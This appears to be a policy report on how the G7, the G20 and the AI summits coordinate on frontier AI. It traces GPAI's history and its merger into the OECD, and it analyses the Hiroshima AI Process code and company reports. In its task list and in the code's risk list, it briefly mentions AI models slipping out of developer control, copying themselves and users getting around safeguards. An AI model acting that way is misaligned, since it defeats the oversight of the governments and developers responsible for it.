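# Allied coordination on frontier AI: the G7, the G20 and the AI summits, and how they could become permanent institutions

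## How the G7, the G20 and the AI summits work, and what would make one permanent

The United States and its allies have discussed how to govern advanced artificial intelligence mainly at the G7, the G20 and the AI summits. The G7 (Group of Seven) brings together the leaders of the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and the European Union also takes part. The G20 is a wider group of nineteen states, including China, India and Russia, plus the European Union and the African Union. The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and moved to Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, with Geneva due in 2027. Governments make promises to one another at all three, but none has a permanent staff, and the host changes every year or so.

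### Frontier AI and the four tasks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year has usually fallen behind by the next. A few companies, most of them American, build these models, but their effects reach other countries. For example, a model that can find flaws in widely used software puts every country that runs the software at risk.

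*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) traced the G7 leaders' interest in AI to two recent shocks. One was the release of Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, which showed the leaders how vulnerable the computer systems of their armed forces, governments and companies were. The other was a US government order, issued a few days before the June 2026 G7 summit, that cut off anyone connected with the other members from the newest American models. Kirton, a member of a University of Toronto team that follows the summits, also thought the companies had a motive to cooperate, because they would rather not face eight different sets of national rules. He wrote during the summit, so his account gives the leaders' reasons to cooperate but cannot show whether they did.

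Cooperation on frontier AI comes down to four tasks:

- Testing models. Government specialists try out a model to learn whether it can, for example, help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon. Several governments can divide this work, agree on methods and accept one another's results.
- Warning each other of incidents. When a model causes harm, or slips out of its developer's control, the government that learns of it first tells the others.
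- Granting or limiting access to models. Governments and developers decide which foreign agencies and companies may use a restricted model, and on what conditions.
- Aligning export controls. These are national rules that require a licence to sell sensitive goods abroad, such as the advanced chips that AI developers use. They work poorly if a buyer whom one country refuses can go to another.

All four go on throughout the year, but a summit lasts two or three days, so much depends on who does the work between summits.

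### A year in the G7

The G7 has no charter, secretariat or formal membership criteria, as the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, notes in its guide to the group. The presidency does the organising, and members take turns holding it for a calendar year in a fixed order: France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada. The European Union attends the summit but does not chair it. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), the presidency hosts the summit, organises the ministerial and technical meetings, supplies the resources for the group's work and decides which outside countries to invite.

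France took over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2026 with a plan for almost 60 working groups and seven ministerial tracks, including finance, foreign affairs and digital matters. French officials did the staff work. The French Treasury oversaw the finance track with the Banque de France, the country's central bank, as it describes in *France's G7 Presidency in 2026*.

Each leader's personal representative, called a sherpa, does the negotiating. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its guide *G7*, describes three or four sherpa meetings before each summit and several afterwards for follow-up. Each sherpa has one deputy for finance, one for foreign policy and security, and one for subjects such as development and the environment. In 2026 the sherpas met first at Versailles in January and then at Aix-en-Provence in March, according to the calendar in the G7 Research Group's *The Road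 to France's 2026 G7 Evian Summit*.

Below the sherpas, working groups of officials each handle one subject. Each group has a mandate to write a report or negotiate wording, and meets two or three times during the year. Ministers meet separately, mostly in the six months before the summit, and some of their conclusions go into the leaders' text. In 2026, the digital track handled AI. The French presidency issued a paper, dated 6 May, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). On 29 May, the digital ministers met in Paris and adopted a declaration on technology and a separate text on AI openness.

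Then the leaders meet and issue a statement, which the presidency drafts and the sherpas negotiate. The members usually decide by consensus, according to the G7/G20 Documents Database, so one government can hold up a sentence it dislikes. The result is usually a single long communiqué, but for the summit at Évian-les-Bains on 15–17 June 2026, the G7 Research Group's calendar lists nine separate leaders' texts, on subjects from critical minerals to Ebola.

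Meetings continue after the summit. In 2026 the finance ministers met again on 31 August and the foreign ministers on 21 September, and the leaders issued a statement on energy on 2 October. The presidency may also call an emergency meeting at any time, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The presidency changes hands at the end of December, passing to the United States for 2027. The new presidency sets its own priorities, and no rule requires it to keep the old working groups.

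Some checking of promises continues after the handover. In 2009 the members set up an Accountability Working Group, which reports each year on one or several fields of G7 activity and every three years on all of them. The OECD, a treaty organisation of mostly rich democracies, also runs an AI reporting system for companies on the G7's behalf. Outsiders score members' compliance too. Kirton put it at 74 per cent for the AI and quantum-computing commitments of the 2018 and 2025 summits, and at 91 per cent for the AI, quantum and digital commitments of 2025. Because modest or vague promises are easier to keep, a high score need not mean that much changed.

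### What the G20 and the AI summits do differently

The G20 also has a yearly presidency, sherpas, working groups and a leaders' declaration, but its rotation is more complicated. According to the G20's website under South Africa's presidency, the countries are split into five groups of up to four. The groups take turns, and the members of each group decide among themselves who will hold the presidency. The host sets up a temporary secretariat for its year, according to the GPFI, the G20's partnership on financial inclusion. The past, present and next presidencies work together as a "troika" to provide continuity.

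Twenty of the G20's 21 members answered a survey for the South African Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025). Fewer than half agreed that the rotating presidency and the troika had been effective in following up past commitments, and 35 per cent thought the G20 had not carried out its agreements effectively. About 70 per cent said the G20 had no easily accessible archive of its own documents, and many relied on the University of Toronto's. Yet 80 per cent considered the current level of informality appropriate. Several members wanted better monitoring, but others warned against monitoring commitments more closely, arguing that the G20 reaches consensus because its commitments are not binding. It would therefore be hard to improve continuity while keeping the informality that most members want.

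The change of host in 2026 showed how much one presidency can alter the G20. The group had 21 working groups in 2025. In *America Welcomes a New G20*, US secretary of state Rubio (2025) announced that the American presidency would use four working groups on three themes before a leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026. The United States also barred South Africa from that summit. *The US G20 Presidency*, published by SAIIA, a South African research institute that had helped with the 2025 review, called this a precedent for later presidencies and questioned whether the troika could still ensure continuity. The institute has a national stake in the dispute, but the problem is clear, because South Africa was the past presidency in that year's troika.

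The AI summits are less formally organised. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) described them as an improvised sequence and listed what the organisers had yet to settle: who hosts, who provides a secretariat, who takes part, who sets the agenda and how often to meet. They wanted a more formal structure but credited the unusual format for the early results, which included a declaration by governments, safety commitments by AI companies and an international scientific report. Companies have a larger part in them than in the G7. By Kirton's count, the session with AI executives at Évian was only the second time G7 leaders had met business representatives in a formal summit session.

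### Treaties and political commitments

None of the three forums is based on a treaty, which is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A political commitment is a promise that governments intend to keep but that has no legal force. It can take the form of a communiqué, a declaration or a memorandum of understanding.

Treaties are slow to make. After governments negotiate and sign the text, each must ratify it, usually with its parliament's consent. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. Most treaties with many parties take effect only after a set number of them have ratified. Changing the text can mean repeating much of this process. For instance, a treaty that covered AI models above a fixed amount of computing power would need amending whenever that figure went out of date, unless the drafters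 had put the figure in an annex that was easier to amend.

A treaty gives states three things that a communiqué cannot. First, it creates a legal duty that passes to the next government and lasts until the state formally withdraws. Second, it makes funding more secure because it can oblige each member to pay a set share of the costs, although legislatures still have to vote the money and sometimes pay late. Third, it can give an organisation immunity from lawsuits in national courts and protect its files from search, which would matter to a body that held confidential test results or reports of unfixed weaknesses. Some bodies without a treaty get part of this protection by operating within an organisation that has one.

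Political scientists call the lighter arrangement an informal intergovernmental organisation. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) defines it by three conditions. It is an association of at least three states and is high-level, meaning that those who attend can make political commitments for their governments. Its members share explicit expectations but have no formal treaty. They meet repeatedly but have no secretariat or other formal institution. The G7 and the G20 both meet these conditions.

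The AI summits are a borderline case. *Organization without delegation* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2013) excludes conference series whose participants are invited guests rather than members, but says such a series might qualify later if it acquired some structure. The 2020 version excludes "ad hoc" conferences but admits recurrent meetings, so it is debatable whether the AI summits qualify after four meetings under four hosts.

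According to the 2013 article, states choose informality for speed, flexibility, less bureaucracy, protection of their sovereignty and close control of information. The last two matter most in security. In Vabulas and Snidal's later data, 32 per cent of informal bodies deal mainly with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal ones. One of these informal bodies is the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose 35 members apply a common export policy to an agreed list of missile parts, with no legal obligation to do so. Governments might do the same for AI chips. Abbott and Biersteker (2024), in *Soft Pooling*, distinguish between states taking decisions together and states authorising an international body to act for them. In informal organisations, states only take decisions together.

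### Six features of a permanent body

Whether a body has a treaty is a separate question from whether it is permanent. Vabulas and Snidal point to some organisations that have a secretariat but no treaty, and others that have a treaty but no secretariat. Six features matter for a body that is meant to work between summits and outlast any one host.

A continuing mandate is a statement of purpose that stays in force until the members change it, so the work can continue without a new decision from each host. A secretariat is the permanent staff that prepares meetings, keeps records and checks that decisions are carried out. A budget is the body's own money, separate from the host's funds for the year.

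A membership rule sets who belongs and how others may join or leave. The G7's membership is settled, but no rule governs it. The members admitted Russia in the 1990s and excluded it in 2014, after its invasion of Crimea, without a charter to guide them. The G20 has expanded once, when it admitted the African Union in 2023, and several members have asked for a clear procedure for further applications. A decision rule sets how many members must agree before the body can act. Follow-up is a regular check on whether members have kept their promises. It can range from a list of actions to peer review, in which members assess one another's performance against agreed standards.

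| Feature | G7 | G20 | AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing mandate | By custom only; themes change with the presidency | Political mandate since 2009, for economic cooperation | None; each summit depends on a willing host |
| Secretariat | None; the host's officials | None; a temporary one in the host country | None; the host's officials |
| Budget | None; the host pays | None; the host pays | None; the host pays |
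| Membership rule | Settled list, no formal criteria | Settled list, no clear procedure for enlargement | None; the host invites |
| Decision rule | Consensus, by custom | Consensus, which leaders have reaffirmed | None; each government chooses whether to sign |
| Follow-up of promises | Partial: regular reports on selected fields | Partial: some working groups and outside organisations report | No common system |

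Of the 149 informal bodies since 1815 that Vabulas and Snidal identified, 36 became more formal: 21 added a secretariat, four adopted a treaty and 11 did both. The change took more than 20 years on average for those that did both. Another 19 ended without a successor, and the remaining 94 still existed in 2017 with neither a treaty nor a secretariat, at an average age of 19 years. Vabulas and Snidal generally counted a body as alive if it had been active at any time in the previous ten years, so these figures don't measure how much work the bodies did.

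## The first G7 work on AI and the Global Partnership on AI, 2016 to 2024

The G7's work on AI began when its ministers for information and communication technology met in Takamatsu, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2016, their first meeting in 21 years. Two weeks before the meeting, *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), a report in the newspaper The Nation, said that the Japanese government wanted international rules that AI developers would have to follow, partly to stop AI programs from running out of control.

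Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese communications minister, chaired the meeting and proposed eight draft principles for AI research and development. According to The Japan Times (2016), these included human control of AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy. She wanted the G7 to lead international talks on turning them into a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework, and the other countries agreed, according to slides that Tsuchiya (2018) presented at a UN-backed forum. The Japan Times reported only general support for further discussion.

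The G7 (2016) ministers' joint declaration does not include the eight principles. It mentions AI in a short passage on emerging technologies, alongside 5G networks and robotics. The ministers promised to encourage research and to consider wider social and economic effects, and they left any follow-up to "the Presidency's discretion". According to the transcript published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Joint Press Conference* (2016), the German representative asked at the closing press conference for a meeting every year. Italy held one in Turin in 2017, where ministers spoke of "human-centric" AI, and Canada convened innovation ministers in Montreal in March 2018, according to their G7 (2018) statement.

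At their June 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Quebec, the G7 leaders agreed to the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It has twelve commitments, eleven of which begin with a verb such as "promote", "support" or "encourage". Several concern skills, jobs and the inclusion of women and other under-represented groups. Others deal with privacy, small companies' use of AI, and trade practices such as forcing foreign firms to hand over technology. On safety, the leaders agreed to promote industry research, to foster guidance on when people should intervene in AI decisions, and to encourage voluntary codes of conduct for digital security. They set no deadlines, promised no money and gave nobody the job of checking whether the commitments were met.

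### The plan for a climate-style panel

Canada and France wanted something more lasting, and on 7 June 2018, the day before the Charlevoix summit opened, they called for an international study group on AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a group of government, scientific, industry and civil-society experts who could work independently, with "a small permanent structure" to support them.

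In December 2018 Canada and France announced the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Simonite (2020) reported in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* that they modelled it on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Scientists on the climate panel assess the published research and governments approve the summaries, which makes it hard for those governments to dispute the findings afterwards. The AI panel was to write reports and assessments at its members' request "to guide AI policy development", according to the mandate the Prime Minister of Canada published. A draft in the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) added an independent secretariat, a steering committee and a yearly meeting of experts to produce a report. Participating countries would commit to considering and advancing the panel's conclusions.

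Six of the G7 countries supported the plan, but the United States refused. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the panel "could be too heavy-handed" and might hold back AI development. She also expected it to duplicate the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of AI principles that the United States had endorsed. Cédric O, the French digital minister, replied that Western countries needed common rules to avoid a Chinese model in which AI is used to control the population. Because the panel could not have regulated companies or given legally binding advice, Parker's worry about restriction concerned the influence its advice might gain.

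The United States changed its position in May 2020, while it held the G7 presidency. Michael Kratsios, the White House chief technology officer, said that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology", according to an Associated Press report in the Inquirer, *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*. The White House opinion article *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020) gave the same reason and announced that G7 technology ministers would agree to launch the Global Partnership on AI that week.

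The body they launched had a new name, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), and a base at the OECD. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) attributed the name to US membership, saying that the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. It added that the United States favoured the OECD as host and wanted to shape the new body from within. However, French president Emmanuel Macron had announced the OECD secretariat in October 2019, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The new name was in use by January 2020. If these changes were concessions to Washington, Canada and France made them months before the United States joined.

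### Members, structure and money

GPAI began work on 15 June 2020 with fifteen founding members: the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. The members set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and asked GPAI's experts to look at how AI could help with the Covid-19 pandemic (*Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, agreed to co-chair the responsible AI group, which organisers hoped would give the new body credibility (Science|Business, *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*).

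Members revised the rules in GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022). By then the partnership had five main parts:

- The council, on which every member sat, set the direction and made the final decisions. Ministers met once a year and officials three times. If a member objected to a proposal, a two-thirds majority could still pass it.
- The steering committee, with six government representatives and six experts, assembled the yearly work plan from projects that the working groups proposed.
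- The expert working groups carried out those projects. Their members served three-year terms as individuals, and did not speak for a country or employer.
- The secretariat, at the OECD in Paris, supported the council and the steering committee.
- The centres of expertise gave the working groups administrative and research support. Montreal looked after responsible AI and data governance. Paris, run by the French computing institute Inria, had the other two groups. Japan later added a centre in Tokyo.

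On paper, GPAI was much closer to a permanent body than the G7. It had a written mission, staff, a voting rule and a procedure for admitting members, and its council could expel a member that departed from the shared principles. But membership created no legal obligations, and the secretariat depended on a hosting agreement between Canada, France and the OECD that ran only to December 2023.

GPAI's secretariat had a small budget and no guaranteed funding. Members were expected to share its costs equally, and by 2024 each owed 54,000 euros, according to a concept note by GPAI (2024). If all 29 members had paid in full, the secretariat would have received about 1.6 million euros a year. Brookings estimated that a new international body needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because Canada, France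 and Japan paid for their own GPAI centres separately. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The need for regular funding became clear only gradually, and uncertainty over money led to frequent staff turnover.

GPAI did better at recruiting countries. It grew from 15 members to 29 in four years, adding Argentina, Brazil and Senegal among others, and Andrew Wyckoff, writing for Brookings, called this its "most demonstrable success". Its working groups produced reports, tools and datasets, and its experts jointly wrote an annual report, but Wyckoff found "a dearth of useful outputs". Over the same period the OECD and its expert network produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to define and track AI incidents. Wyckoff is a former OECD director, so he may have judged his old employer's rival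 harshly. But GPAI's members later chose to put its work under the OECD.

### Why it had little influence on frontier AI

GPAI's members disagreed about what it was for. Many of the experts had joined expecting to recommend policy, as Canada and France had first proposed. According to Brookings, the United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that policy should stay with government officials at institutions such as the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to supply practical tools for carrying out policies made elsewhere.

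The 2022 GPAI terms settled the matter in favour of the governments. The partnership would concentrate on applying AI "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and it would not work on national defence. These limits excluded much of what governments now discuss as frontier AI. Whether a model could help someone attack a military network is a defence question, and a rule about when a company may release such a model is policy. GPAI's experts could still study safety, but they had no authority over developers, and no government relied on them to decide anything.

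The centres in Montreal and Paris organised the working groups, so GPAI's substantive work went through institutions in two countries. According to the Brookings account, other members felt little ownership of it, and even the OECD had no clear way to contribute. Members also could not easily help fund the centres, because it is "nearly impossible" for one government to give money to another government's centre. These arrangements suited Canada and France, which wanted to lead an independent institution, but gave other governments little reason to send it important work.

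Parker's prediction of duplication proved partly right. By 2024 the OECD was running one secretariat for GPAI and another for its own AI work. But the governments that kept GPAI out of policy had helped cause this duplication by confining GPAI to practical tools, which the OECD's experts were also making. The G7 later had the OECD run the reporting system for its 2023 code of conduct for AI developers.

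### The merger of 2024

Members failed to negotiate a replacement for the hosting agreement during 2023, so they extended it by six months, to 30 June 2024. A working group that began with 18 members met five times between January and May. According to GPAI's concept note, the group offered two options: keep the existing structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or combine with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name.

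The executive council, made up of officials from all the members, chose the second option on 7 March. Macron and Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau talked privately about GPAI at the G7 summit in Italy in June, Science|Business reported. The officials approved the final plan on 26 June, four days before the secretariat's hosting arrangement expired, and gave ministers two days to object. Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July.

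The new partnership began with 44 countries and the European Union. It brought in 16 OECD countries that had stayed out of GPAI, and kept GPAI's six members from outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. All were to take part "on an equal footing". One member had asked for clearer wording on equality and control of the budget, understandably, since the partnership's budget would become part of the OECD's.

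The merger solved the funding problem by putting most of the secretariat's costs on the OECD's core budget. Countries that do not pay into that budget now owe 20,000 euros a year, less than half the old contribution. Members gave up some freedom in return, adopting the OECD's rules of procedure and replacing the two-thirds vote with consensus. The centres kept a place on the steering group but have no vote in the plenary, the main working body. Their projects need the plenary's approval to carry the GPAI name. The centres can run other projects under a related brand, without money from the partnership's budget.

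Those involved presented the merger as a success. The OECD (2024) said that it combined the expertise of the two organisations and would extend their reach. India, which chaired the meeting, stressed in the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (2024) that members had reached a consensus. Two months after the announcement, before the new arrangements had been tried, Brookings predicted that the merger would give members more say and steadier funding, and would let the experts' findings feed into OECD recommendations.

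### The partnership in 2026

GPAI now has 46 member countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since the merger. To join, a country must adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation, show that it actively promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and be able to nominate qualified experts. The existing members must then agree unanimously. Saudi Arabia's admission suggests that members do not apply the human-rights condition very strictly.

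The plenary meets twice a year to discuss AI governance, approve the work programme and endorse reports. Ministers meet as the council, most recently alongside the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 500 experts take part in the working groups, and the centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo test projects and help to expand them. The OECD also brought an expert group on AI incidents into the merger. That group's work is the closest GPAI comes to the tasks of frontier cooperation, although defining and tracking incidents is slower than warning another government about a dangerous model.

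GPAI had staff, members and a budget, yet its secretariat came within four days of losing its home. Closing it would have disappointed the experts and embarrassed Canada and France, but no government would have lost a test result, a security warning or access to a model. Members therefore had little to lose if the talks failed in 2023. Weak funding and the dominance of two countries also hurt GPAI, and it is impossible to tell from a single case which mattered most. More money would probably have kept its staff in place for longer, but it would not have given them a larger role, because governments had already decided to make AI policy elsewhere. Members of a standing body for frontier AI would have to agree on a job they are willing to hand over to it before they settle its committees.

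## The Hiroshima AI Process, 2023 to 2026

Japan held the G7 presidency again in 2023, seven years after the Takamatsu meeting. By then, companies were releasing generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. At their Hiroshima summit that May, the G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) by telling their ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, presents the process as a response to the rapid spread of generative models.

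On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct, both for organisations that develop advanced AI. In December the digital ministers adopted a wider package, with principles for everyone who develops or uses AI, and the leaders then endorsed it. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, calls the package the first of its kind from the G7's leaders. The Charlevoix vision dates from 2018, but it contained promises by governments, whereas the Hiroshima code consists mostly of requests to developers.

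The two October documents have the same eleven headings. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* give a short explanation under each, and the code adds detail, such as a list of risks to test for. The code is weaker on training data, however. Under the principles, developers should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", but the code lists transparency only as one of several measures they "could" take.

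The leaders offered the code as voluntary guidance for developers to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". They left each jurisdiction free to apply it in its own way and promised to propose tools for monitoring it, in consultation with the OECD and GPAI.

### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* says in its firmest sentence, before the numbered actions, that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 did not define a substantial risk or give anyone the job of deciding when a model poses one.

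Actions 1 and 2 are about finding and reducing risks. Before and after release, developers should test their models, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The leaders listed seven kinds of risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
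- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals and society, such as bias and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity

Developers "commit to devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate". After release, they should watch for misuse and newly discovered weaknesses. The G7 encouraged them only to "consider" making it easier for outsiders to report problems, for example by offering prizes.

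Actions 3, 4 and 5 concern disclosure. Developers should publish a report on every significant new release, including details of safety evaluations and red-teaming results. This is fairly specific, although the developer decides which releases are significant. Developers should also share information about security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, both with other organisations and, "as appropriate", with public authorities. The code does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name an authority to receive the report. Under Action 5, developers should also write and disclose risk-management policies and train their staff to follow them.

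Action 6 covers security and has some of the most concrete wording. Developers should limit access to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's permission. They should also have a programme to detect threats from their own employees. But the level of cybersecurity need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances", and developers judge what that means.

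Actions 7, 10 and 11 cover technical practices. Developers should use watermarks or similar methods to identify AI-generated content "where technically feasible". The G7 encouraged them to contribute to international standards, manage the quality of their data, and protect personal information and copyright.

Finally, under actions 8 and 9, developers should prioritise safety research and AI systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education. The G7 did not specify a sum of money or share of staff, so a developer with a small safety team could claim to meet action 8.

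### From a code to a questionnaire

Italy held the presidency in 2024 and took up the promise of monitoring. At Trento in March, the digital ministers asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how developers applied the code. The Italian presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024) reports that the OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from companies, academics and civil-society groups, and that 20 organisations from ten countries tested it between 9 July and 6 September. None of the organisations came from France or Italy. The OECD also compared the draft with other AI reporting systems to avoid duplication and built a website for the questionnaire. Reporting opened on 7 February 2025, in connection with the Paris AI summit.

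Japan had meanwhile kept a role of its own by launching the Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the process, in May 2024. The group had 66 member countries and regions in March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The Friends Group has met in person twice, both times in Tokyo, and announced an action plan at the second meeting.

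A Partners' Community of companies and international organisations began in February 2025 with 16 members and had 38 a year later, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the World Bank. Partners help governments in the Friends Group put the process into practice and encourage developers to submit reports. But companies from some Friends Group countries were not eligible to report. In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues counted 13 such countries, among them Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, though they were unsure about three EU members.

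The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, each matched to some of the eleven actions. One question is yes-or-no, and the others have open text boxes with no minimum or maximum length.

A company fills in the form online and confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the secretariat then checks that the company is from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Staff do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD publishes the whole report and lists the company under a "HAIP Brand", which is neither an endorsement nor a certificate that the company follows the code. Companies are supposed to report every year.

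The system's only penalty is that the OECD can remove a company from the brand page if the company goes more than a year without reporting, gives inaccurate information or acts against what it reported. Since the secretariat does not check the answers, it would probably have to rely on journalists, researchers or former employees to discover that a company was not doing what it reported.

### The first round of reports

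The OECD received 25 reports in 2025, nine of them from Japanese organisations. Its September analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered the 20 that had arrived by then. Larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and informed clients directly through contracts, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). The OECD's earlier review of the first 19 reports, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, found that tools for verifying AI-generated content were still at an early stage and that companies differed in how much they disclosed about training data. Both analyses describe what companies wrote about themselves.

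Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the reports also varied widely, partly because the form had little structure. Hersey also noted how much the companies emphasised European Union legislation as an influence on their AI governance. Some of the practices in the reports would therefore probably exist without the G7 code.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. Thirteen reports described company-wide practices, ten also covered particular models, and one focused more on models. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. The survey respondents came from LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so they may not represent the industry. The criticisms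 of the reports are easier to check because the reports are public.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

On risk assessment, OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases a model rated "High" or further develops one rated "Critical". The G7 code has no such thresholds, so OpenAI's policy is stricter on this point.

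OpenAI also gave a good account of who tests its models. It said more than 100 outside red-teamers, speaking 45 languages, had worked on GPT-4o. It also named the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo. But its answers on risk assessment included no ratings or test scores for any model. For details, it referred readers to the system cards it publishes with new models. Asked about systemic risks, it wrote about child protection, elections, research on AI's effects and work with governments. It did not discuss how a failure could spread through a city or an industry, which is one of the seven risks on the G7's list.

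OpenAI's answers on incidents are vaguer. It said that it records "significant" incidents, investigates their causes and keeps notes on the lessons. It informs customers and partners directly, makes legal disclosures "where required" and "occasionally" publishes an account. It also said that it shares some findings about malicious use with other companies and relevant authorities. It did not say what it considers significant, which authority it would warn or how soon. Its answers are still consistent with the code, because the G7 left the same three matters open.

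Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is only ten pages long. For nearly every question, including most of those on risk and incidents, the company directed readers to sections of its website. It also said it had signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The linked pages contain real information, and Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, for example, explains how outsiders can report security flaws. But Anthropic can rewrite those pages at any time, so the report is a poor record of what the company was doing in April 2025.

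That web page links the same practices to both the G7 code and other pledges, including the companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, so it is hard to say what, if anything, the code changed at Anthropic.

Microsoft, by contrast, submitted 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues thought companies under heavy public scrutiny might give less detail than they could, preferring to point to documents they control. They also blamed the questions, many of which were about whether a company did something, not how, so a company could answer truthfully by saying it had a policy.

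### Version 2.0 and the missing developers

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, around the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. Version 2.0 separates companies that develop models from those that build applications and those that only use AI systems, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it (OECD, 2026). It is also simpler and more structured, mainly to attract small and medium-sized firms, and it covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, and the OECD encouraged them to report by 1 September to be included in its next analysis.

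The OECD's public register, *Browse Reports*, listed 35 reports from 2026 by 30 November, compared with 25 in all of 2025. Ten of the 2026 reports came from French organisations, none of which had reported the year before, so the French presidency seems to have recruited well at home. The register listed no organisation from Britain or Italy in either year. Fewer than half of the organisations that had pledged in May had a 2026 report in the register by the end of November, and nine of the 25 that reported in 2025 had not reported again.

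| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026, by 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes | No, despite a pledge in May |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No, despite a pledge in May |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

Meta, xAI and Mistral are the most important developers from G7 countries that have not reported. No Chinese developer has reported either, and China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI. A government that wanted to compare how all the leading developers handle dangerous capabilities would therefore need other sources for several of them.

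Wider participation does not solve this problem. A report by RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, may help other transport operators that want to use AI, but it adds little to what governments know about frontier models. Small firms also found parts of the first questionnaire hard to answer because the information belonged to their suppliers. The new division by role should help with that and make model developers easier to compare.

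### Why it has lasted

The Hiroshima process is arguably the G7's most durable product on AI. GPAI is older, but it lost its separate structure in the 2024 merger. Italy added the Hiroshima process's reporting system in 2024. In 2025 Canada turned the leaders' attention to helping businesses adopt AI, but kept the process as a way to build public trust. Canada's digital ministers' meeting noted "the interest in its continued uptake". France then oversaw the launch of version 2.0.

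The Hiroshima Process has continued in large part because of the OECD. Its staff wrote the questionnaire, run the website, and publish and analyse the reports, so the work doesn't stop when the G7 presidency moves to another country. Japan hosts the Friends Group's meetings, and the companies write the reports. A new presidency can keep all this going with a sentence of support in a declaration and an occasional request to the OECD.

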